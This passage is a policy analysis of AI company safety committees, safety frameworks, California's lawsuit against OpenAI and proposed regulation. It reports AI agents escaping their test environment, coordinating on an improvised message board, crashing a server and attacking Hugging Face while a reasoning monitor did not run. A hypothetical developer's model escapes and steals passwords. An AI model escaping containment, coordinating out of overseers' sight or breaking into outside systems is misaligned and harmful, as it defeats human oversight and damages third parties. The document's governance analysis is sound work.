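Christiano does not appear to have been chosen to agree with managers. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also brings expertise, the feature of bank risk committees with the clearest benefit in Stulz and colleagues' data. But his appointment came weeks after a serious incident and weeks before a deadline set by two attorneys general, so it is hard to know which, if either, prompted it.

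However, the Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, which implies a company value of $500 billion and a target of roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this incentive might bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. The rule that members consider only OpenAI's mission may not remove this bias, since a richer charity could do more for the mission.

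### The committee and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain, which relied mostly on OpenAI's disclosures. The length of the attack comes from California's later lawsuit.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
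|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that were supposed to be isolated start exchanging messages on an improvised board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advise that stopping them "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI, having patched the server, resumes the tests |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days |
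| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff had to decide at least twice, on 27 June and again before 7 July, whether to continue the tests. These look like safety decisions the SSC has a right to approve, since its remit covers the development of models as well as their release. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether it took part in the decisions. Сизов reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September, and that OpenAI did not answer a question from the news site TechCrunch about his view of them.

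One explanation is that the committee works mainly by reviewing models before release. All the delays Kolter described came from such reviews. The attack happened during testing, when there was no launch to approve, so a committee that waits for a final review would have had nothing to decide. If so, the SSC's veto came too late in the process to help, even if its members were willing to use it.

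In the committee's defence, managers didn't know much about the attack either. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were behind it. The company has acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A diligent committee that read everything managers had might still have missed the attack itself. It would have had a better chance of catching the warnings in May and June if someone had passed them on.

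OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain calls this role appropriate, but the committee is badly placed to judge whether it should itself have acted sooner.

OpenAI slowed down afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by 18 August the company had paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold, and promised a monitoring system that would raise an alert within 30 minutes. The article attributes these steps to the company and does not mention the SSC. They could reflect the committee's influence, but managers facing angry customers and a police report had plenty of reasons to take them without it.

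### The framework that the law can enforce

OpenAI describes its safety procedures in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* is voluntary, and its current version dates from April 2025. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the document California's law requires. It also serves as a public summary of the document required by the EU's Code of Practice.

Not For Private Gain calls the second document "watered-down" and lists several promises it leaves out, including the decisions that the Preparedness Framework assigns to the SAG. The left column below follows the campaign's account of the voluntary framework, and the right column follows the text of the legal one.

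| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold | The SAG's responsibility | A "holistic judgment", with no decision-maker named |
| Deciding whether safeguards are good enough | The SAG's responsibility | No decision-maker named, but the SAG's recommendations inform the written justification |
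| A model that reaches the critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No release while the risk is unacceptable, and no express duty to stop development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outside testers | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight |
| The SSC | No mention of its power to halt releases | Sees important changes to the framework |

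The campaign is right about OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The legal framework mentions the group three times but never gives it the power to decide anything. The group's recommendations help OpenAI explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, outside experts may help it assess a planned release, and it is one of seven groups or officials who can propose changes to the framework. OpenAI's legal department oversees the updates and decides which are necessary, much like the university compliance offices Babb describes.

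The loss is limited because OpenAI's leaders could always overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The voluntary framework gave the group the job of making a judgement, which the leaders then had to accept or reject. OpenAI could comply fully with the legal framework while someone else made that judgement, and an official reading that framework would not know that the group's role was missing.

The SSC's absence is more surprising. It has a contractual right to approve releases, but the legal framework gives it no part in them. For EU purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risks instead. This may be because the Irish company is the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU. Still, the Code of Practice gave OpenAI an obvious opportunity to name the SSC, its strongest committee, as the overseer.

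OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases. It is unclear whether this reference makes the appendix enforceable. A lawyer for the state could argue that OpenAI had adopted the appendix, and OpenAI could reply that it was only background.

The newer document is better in some ways. OpenAI must assess it at least once a year and publish a log of important changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI also promises a yearly review in the Preparedness Framework, but by September 2026 it had not updated the framework for 17 months, and the text still did not reflect the restructuring. An enforceable duty seems to have produced a more up-to-date document, though one with fewer promises.

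### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

When OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework, it said that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The legal framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. It also states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the laws, does not depend on how much computing power was used in training.

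That is a sensible reason, because a company would not want to rewrite its internal safety policy every time a legislature changed a definition, and its engineers may worry about dangers that no law covers.

But OpenAI also has the usual legal reason to promise little in a framework that California can enforce. Suppose several SAG members are away and managers assess an urgent safeguard without them. If the legal framework assigned that decision to the SAG, OpenAI would have broken the law even if the managers judged correctly. The fine would be small for OpenAI, but a proven violation brings bad publicity and encourages other lawsuits.

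In a similar earlier dispute, critics claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI published its narrower framework three months later. The dispute may have prompted the change, but the approach of EU enforcement in August would also explain the timing.

Not For Private Gain argues that the legal framework casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to anything that appears only in the voluntary one. This goes a little too far. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had met the Preparedness Framework's critical threshold for hacking ability and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI would be unlikely to do this if it had abandoned the voluntary framework.

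The campaign has a better complaint about how OpenAI chose safeguards for Astra. The Preparedness Framework contains no safeguards for critical models because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before OpenAI had done so. OpenAI then chose Astra's safeguards while it was still revising the framework, so the SAG and the SSC had no agreed standard for judging them. A committee can still object without such a standard, but managers can more easily dismiss the objection as a matter of opinion.

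### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous "without proper oversight" after assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

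OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state's allegations remain unproven.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. If the SSC had seen the full list before the summer, it had strong grounds to intervene. Otherwise, Bonta's office learned more in a few weeks than the committee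 had, even though the committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board.

The case also complicates the reasoning behind two frameworks. Bonta sued under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which do not depend on OpenAI's legal framework. If a company told the public that a committee must approve its models and then ignored the committee, the state could call that misleading wherever the promise appeared. A committee described only in a voluntary document therefore has some legal protection.

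The unfair competition law offers fairly weak protection, though. It allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine under the frontier AI law. The larger threat is that a judge could order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits. Companies may also respond to cases like this by making fewer public promises about their committees.

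Bonta, who secured the SSC's powers in 2025, is now suing the committee's parent, the Foundation. If the case settles, he could ask for staff for the SSC or a duty to tell it about every escape. He could also rely on an outside monitor, as the FTC proposed for Meta when it had doubts about the company's privacy programme. Adding staff or a reporting duty would be the clearest case so far of government action strengthening the committee.

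### Anthropic's trustees and the other developers

Anthropic also keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for California's law. Like OpenAI, it has said that the voluntary policy can go further than the law requires. Since two competitors chose the same arrangement, OpenAI probably did not write its legal framework mainly to demote the SAG.

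Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model that might have crossed a danger threshold. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trustees would therefore have been informed before a release, but they would not have voted on it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these rules may have changed.

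The trustees' main power is still choosing directors, which could matter a great deal in a long disagreement about safety but very little in the week before a launch. The table shows how the Trust and OpenAI's two committees fare on the four tests.

| Test | OpenAI's SSC | OpenAI's SAG | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes, with a new expert member | Yes | Yes |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes, and it has formally requested two delays | No, leaders can overrule it | Only through the directors it appoints, if at all |
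| Does it see the facts in time? | Before release, it can wait for more data; unknown during testing | Unknown, though it assesses models directly | The 2024 policy promised this before some releases |
| Does it have staff and independence? | No visible staff, and most members sat on both boards in 2025 | Its members are employees of the company | Trustees have no financial interest in the company |

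There is much less evidence about the other companies. Google DeepMind has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews its work, but this answers only the first of the four questions in the table. For Meta and xAI, there is little evidence beyond the board committee they promised in the White House Accord.

Microsoft's best-documented case predates AI regulation. The company shared a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, and in 2024 it admitted that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed the test. Managers could therefore bypass the board when no regulator oversaw them. A similar case under the new laws would be a useful comparison.

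A powerful committee has not obviously prevented serious incidents. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, after the companies accidentally left them in environments that were not sealed off. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's arguably the most serious of these incidents, although the SSC has the strongest formal powers of any committee in the table. This doesn't mean the committee made things worse, because OpenAI was running many agents on difficult hacking tests, and a company that did less of this testing would have had fewer chances to fail.

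### Laws and accidents in the same year

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers only twelve days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and it sent its first formal requests for information six days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. Anyone who compared OpenAI's behaviour in June and September would find the company more cautious in September, but could credit either the regulators or the accident.

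Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the same laws cover most of them, and several had incidents in the same few months. Other developers may also have learned from OpenAI's accident without any official telling them to.

Most of the record also comes from the companies. OpenAI chose what to disclose about the attack, although outside researchers published their own investigation. The restructuring terms require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in this report when the SSC had delayed models, what staff the committee had, and what managers had told it before the attack. The terms don't require that much detail, so the report could leave these questions unanswered.

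Court cases may provide some of the missing information, as they did with Kolter's testimony. If California's case goes to trial, the state's lawyers will be able to ask committee members under oath what they knew in June.

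## Design choices that decide whether a committee keeps its power

OpenAI's SSC has a veto but no visible staff, while its SAG knows the models well but has no veto. A legislature that wants a committee to keep its power therefore needs to protect several things, and some of the protections conflict. Many of these protections could also come from a legal settlement, as the SSC's did, or from a company's own charter.

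### A place in the law

If a statute names the committee, the company can't close it to save money or demote it by rewriting a charter. American research ethics boards have lasted half a century on this basis, but they have lost many reviews to outside firms because the rules don't specify whose board must do them. A law meant to preserve the role of an AI company's committee would have to require that the committee itself, not a contractor, decide on the company's releases.

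The main reason to doubt that a mandate achieves much is that compulsory risk committees had no measurable effect on risk in the bank studies. Officials could test a committee by secretly submitting a model with a known flaw for its review, but that would be expensive, and some of the company's engineers would have to keep the secret. Without such a test, a mandate will probably preserve the committee but achieve little else.

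### Power to stop a release or a training run

An approval right gives a committee more leverage than a veto, which takes effect only if the committee votes no. Under an approval right, managers can't proceed until the committee votes yes, so those in a hurry have to give it whatever it asks for. The SSC used this leverage when it delayed models by asking for more information.

The committee's power to stop work also has to apply early enough. If the SSC's power had expressly covered training runs, tests with hacking tools and internal use, OpenAI's managers would have found it harder to continue the hacking tests without asking the committee.

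Committee members take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product, so they may halt too much work. A time limit would reduce the harm from unnecessary halts. For instance, the committee could halt work for up to 14 days, and only the full board could end the halt early or extend it. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. A large developer can apparently withstand a two-week halt, though perhaps not many such halts.

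### Who appoints and removes the members

A chief executive who appoints the committee's members can get a different decision the next year by appointing different people. The FTC's order made it hard to remove a member of Facebook's privacy committee, but not to deny one re-election. Giving each member one long, non-renewable term would close that gap, because members could not lose a second term by objecting.

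Members with this much security might become lazy or develop conflicts of interest. The law could let the board remove them for listed reasons, such as missing meetings, if the board sent the regulator a written explanation.

Legal protection may still fail in a crisis. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. The directors had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. Delaying one model is a much smaller step, so a committee that did so would be less likely to provoke a revolt.

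### Reporting an overruled objection

The duty to report overruled advice, which Braithwaite made part of enforced self-regulation, can change managers' decisions even if the committee has no veto.

Suppose a delay would cost a company $30 million. Managers think there is a 5% chance that the committee's warning is right, in which case an accident would cost the company $400 million. Going ahead has an expected cost of $20 million, so they overrule the committee. Now suppose the committee's chair must report such a decision to the regulator, and the report creates a 10% chance of an official halt costing $150 million. The expected cost of going ahead rises by $15 million to $35 million, and the managers decide to wait.

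With such a duty, managers wait if they think the warning has at least a 3.75% chance of being right, rather than 7.5%. Critics worry that this makes managers give way too easily. But the company's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. If the accident would cost outsiders another $400 million, the total cost would be $800 million, and 3.75% would be exactly the right threshold for a $30 million delay.

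Requiring each member to record a yes or no vote before every release would make it harder to keep doubts out of the minutes, though a member under pressure could still vote yes.

### Direct access to the regulator

A committee chair who needs a manager's permission to call the regulator may call too late. Many bank risk committee chairs meet their regulators without the chief executive, while the SSC has no regular meeting with California's attorney general. Regular meetings would also let officials ask the committee about problems they have heard about elsewhere.

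Engineers may tell the committee less if they expect its chair to repeat everything to the regulator. Fixed meeting dates would help a little, because a monthly meeting doesn't look like an accusation. The chair should also set part of the agenda. Otherwise the committee may spend its time on the regulator's concerns, as the bank committees seem to have done.

### Staff and money

A safety committee could hire outside testers at the company's expense, just as audit committees can hire advisers.

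It matters who hires the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Auditors hired by the committee would still want repeat business, but the committee has more reason to welcome bad news than the managers of a product launch do.

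Safety researchers are scarce, and a committee that employs ten of them may be taking them away from making models safer. This is a reasonable objection for a small developer, but a weaker one for the largest companies, which can more easily spare the few people a committee would need. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has recently moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

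### Seats for employees

Employees elected to a safety committee may know things that directors don't, such as which test environment is poorly isolated. But Oregon's worker committees seem to have needed a union's support, which most AI employees lack.

The revolt at OpenAI raises a more serious doubt about giving employees control, because the staff used their power to restore the chief executive. Many employees of AI companies also own shares, so a delay can cost them money. Reserving one or two seats for employees, with outsiders in the majority, would let the committee use their knowledge without giving them control.

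A seat would also give worried researchers an alternative to resigning. Fan and Nguyen describe safety experts who left OpenAI in May 2024 because they believed the company had repeatedly failed to address their concerns. Their departure drew attention to the problem but removed some of the people best placed to object to later decisions.

### Candid minutes

Committee members will write more honestly if opposing lawyers can't quote them in court. American states protect the records of hospital committees that review doctors' work for much the same reason.

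A broad privilege could greatly reduce outside scrutiny. The public knows about the SSC's two formal requests for delay because Kolter testified at a trial. Such a privilege might have kept those requests secret, and it might also prevent California's lawyers from finding out what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack.

A narrower rule could protect members' opinions but not their votes, the dates or the documents they were given. A court could then establish that a committee saw a warning on Monday and voted to continue on Tuesday, without learning what members said about the warning. Companies would be tempted to label facts as opinions, so a judge or the regulator would need authority to read the full minutes in private.

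### Lighter inspection for a proven committee

A regulator could inspect a company less often if the company's safety committee had proved effective. The company would then have a financial reason to keep a good committee. California's self-inspecting building sites worked in a similar way.

The reward would have to be fairly large. In the earlier illustration of a weak regulator, the company would prefer a full committee to a token one only if lighter inspection were worth more than $3.6 million a year and the token committee didn't qualify for it.

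Short and Toffel's results suggest that the committee may get worse once the inspectors leave. To guard against this, the regulator could keep some surprise visits, plant flaws for the committee to find, and withdraw the company's exemption from routine inspections for several years after a failure. An accident-free record should not be enough to qualify for the exemption, because serious AI accidents may be rare even at careless companies.

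### A clear split of tasks

Two overseers can do worse than one if each relies on the other, so the law should specify what each must do alone. The committee might decide whether a test can start and whether a model is ready for release. The regulator might check how well the committee works and run its own tests on a sample of models.

Strictly dividing responsibilities between the committee and the regulator could leave gaps. For example, if the committee covers models and the regulator covers computer security, each might think that a model's escape through a badly configured server was the other's responsibility. For the worst dangers, both should run separate tests and record their conclusions before comparing them. This costs more than sharing one set of results, but three layers of oversight missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant partly because they shared the same information.

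### One escape, two committees

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, is testing a model's hacking skills when the model escapes its test environment and reads files on a university's server. Tarn must report serious incidents to the state within three days of learning about them.

Under the first design, Tarn's committee is advisory, meets every fortnight and has no duty to report anything. Under the second, the law names the committee and requires engineers to tell it about any contact with an outside system. The committee can halt tests for up to 14 days, and only the board can lift the halt early. If the board does so, the committee's chair must tell the state within 24 hours.

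| Time | Advisory committee | Committee named in law |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | An engineer notices odd traffic and tells the head of testing, who can pause the tests | The engineer also tells the committee's analyst within an hour |
| Day 1, evening | The head of testing blocks the model's route out. The committee and the state know nothing | The analyst has read the raw logs, and the chair has halted all similar tests |
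| Day 2 | Lawyers decide that the incident is not "serious", and tests resume | The committee votes to continue the halt, and Tarn warns the university. Only the board can restart the tests early |
| Day 4 | The model finds a second route and steals passwords from the university. Nobody notices | Engineers searching for other routes find the second one and close it |
| Day 8 | The university discovers the theft and calls Tarn. The chief executive can now stop the tests | The committee reads the engineers' report and lets the tests resume |
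| Day 11 | The committee hears about both escapes at its regular meeting and can give advice. The state receives Tarn's report on the last permitted day | No second incident has occurred, and the state may still not know about the first |

Under the first design, the people who can stop the tests early also want to finish them. Neither the committee nor the state learns about the problem until a week after the theft. Under the second, someone with no product to launch can act on the first evening.

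The last row also shows a weakness in the second design. A duty to report when managers overrule the committee applies only if the two disagree. If the committee had wrongly agreed to resume the tests on day 2, the state would have heard nothing until the university complained. The ordinary duty to report incidents would therefore have to cover any unauthorised contact with an outside system, even if it did no obvious harm.

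The deadline for reporting an overruled halt may also be too late. Suppose the board lifts the halt on the afternoon of day 3 and tests resume the next morning. The chair could tell the state early that afternoon, after the tests had resumed, and still meet the 24-hour deadline, but the model might already have stolen the passwords. It would be safer to keep the halt in place until, say, 48 hours after the state learns of the board's decision. Even then, the state could do little with the warning unless it had an emergency power to stop the tests.

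Neither design helps if nobody notices the traffic on day 1. The second design also takes Tarn a week of testing, which would be wasted if the model had no other way out.

### A safety committee on every board

Fan and Nguyen, two American law professors, want states to change their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. They compare it to the audit, pay and nominating committees of publicly traded American companies. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would track the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular audits.

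They argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, despite their unusual structures, have had the familiar problems of conflicts of interest and boardroom disputes. They accept that a committee would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but they think the danger justifies the expense.

The proposed committee would have a legal mandate and expert members, but it could only make recommendations to the board, which would decide. The proposal doesn't include a power to halt a release or a duty to tell a regulator about a disagreement. A committee modelled more closely on the audit committee would at least hire and dismiss the safety auditors itself.

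They also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association's website could list researchers willing to serve. The association represents investors in start-ups, so it is a convenient host for the list but poorly suited to protecting independence. American companies can also choose which state's corporate law applies to them, so if only one state adopted strict rules, it might lose some incorporations.

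In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett and two colleagues identified five questions for a company to settle: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who its members are, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. They compared several answers to each question but did not recommend one design for every company.

Schuett was more definite in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). He argued for a team that is independent of senior managers and reports to the directors. It would look for weaknesses in how the company manages risk, give the board a more accurate picture and receive reports from whistleblowers. He thought this was an obvious first step but might not be enough. The team could give part-time directors some of the information they lack, although it would not itself stop a release.

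### OpenAI's blueprint and the brokers' model

OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would give the federal government the main outside role. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, summarised it a month later in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The summary called for federal testing of the most advanced models, led by CAISI. Developers would also have to accept independent audits, report incidents, meet security standards and protect whistleblowers. Lehane wrote that democratic governments should make critical decisions, "not solely" the companies developing frontier AI.

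OpenAI also wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lehane argued that states lack the expertise and access to classified information needed for highly technical reviews, and that conflicting rules would use up resources better spent on safety. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, replied in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the blueprint gives much more detail on federal preemption (the displacement of state laws) than on the test methods, danger thresholds and assessors the system would need.

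The requirements in Lehane's summary don't include an internal committee, although OpenAI has one, the SSC, with a right to approve releases. CAISI's test results could help such a committee, and whistleblower protection could help its members, but a company without a committee would not have to create one. The SSC would probably keep its powers even if Congress displaced state AI laws, because they come from a contract and the supervision of charities.

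OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on an industry body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

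A body of this kind could strengthen internal committees by requiring them for membership. The brokers' regulator already requires each firm to have a chief compliance officer. But if the body tested every AI model before release, managers might treat a pass as final and ask why their own committee still had doubts.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the real dispute was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. DeMarzo and colleagues' model gives him some support. In it, an industry body that serves its members is too lax unless the government threatens to step in. The SEC oversees American brokers in this way. An AI industry body would need a similar overseer and would also have to give smaller companies a say.

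### California's panel

Governor Newsom set up his panel in September 2026 through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that had worked together to defeat companies' security. The panel's recommendations, which he released on 18 November, would put most of the power outside the companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum standards and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment.

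The state would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The panel also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, which would deal with the "soft pressure" that Saurous described. The auditors would give regulators unredacted findings. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

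The panel's strongest proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The company could challenge the order in court after it took effect. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

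This would fill one of the gaps in Tarn's second design, because a chair who reported an overruled halt would be telling somebody who might be able to act. But the power is for emergencies, so the company would still decide whether to release a model that looks somewhat too risky, and the published list of recommendations doesn't say who inside the company should make that decision. The state could help internal committees at little cost by having auditors send their findings to the committee and the regulator at the same time.

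The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants government testing in addition to the companies' own assessments. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but thought the industry should slow down enough to proceed safely.

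His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Companies would have to assess their own models when they begin training them, when they begin using them internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would then test the models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

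This goes further than his position in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of dangerous models and compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, as NDTV Profit reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. Under the framework Anthropic released that month, developers would publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, according to Anthropic's summary in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

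Two of the five principles could help a safety committee, though none requires a company to have one. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, could tell a committee what managers had left out. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next generation, except for safety work. That would give a committee weeks to study the model before the company could use it to speed up work on the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait, Mynavi News reported.

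Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it would be strong enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could easily write a risk report that complied with the law but revealed little. He cites Anthropic's separate framework for California as a precedent. He also says that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

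Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The new Congress may pass a bill, but the White House could oppose it, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### Trusting companies alone, or no internal body at all

Trump would leave much more to the companies. His June executive order kept government access to models voluntary, and he has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. If Trump and Huang are right about the danger, a compulsory committee with power to stop a training run would be expensive and prevent little harm.

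The best argument for voluntary action holds even if the danger is large. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Safety committees could spread the same way, without a law that imposes the wrong design on every company.

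But Amodei himself doesn't think this is enough. He writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". One careless company could endanger everybody, and it may be the one that cares least about what recruits think. He also disagrees with people who would rely on lawsuits alone, and wants regulation too. Compensation comes after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

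Other critics distrust the companies too much to expect any internal arrangement to work. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". On this view, a better charter won't change committee members' interests, because they work for the same company as the people they check, have the same colleagues and often own the same shares.

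This is a strong argument against relying on a committee alone, but a weaker one for abolishing committees, because outside evaluators need somebody inside the company to give them access. If that person is a product manager, the evaluators may see only what the product team wants them to see. A committee with its own right to the test logs could show them the rest, if its members were willing.
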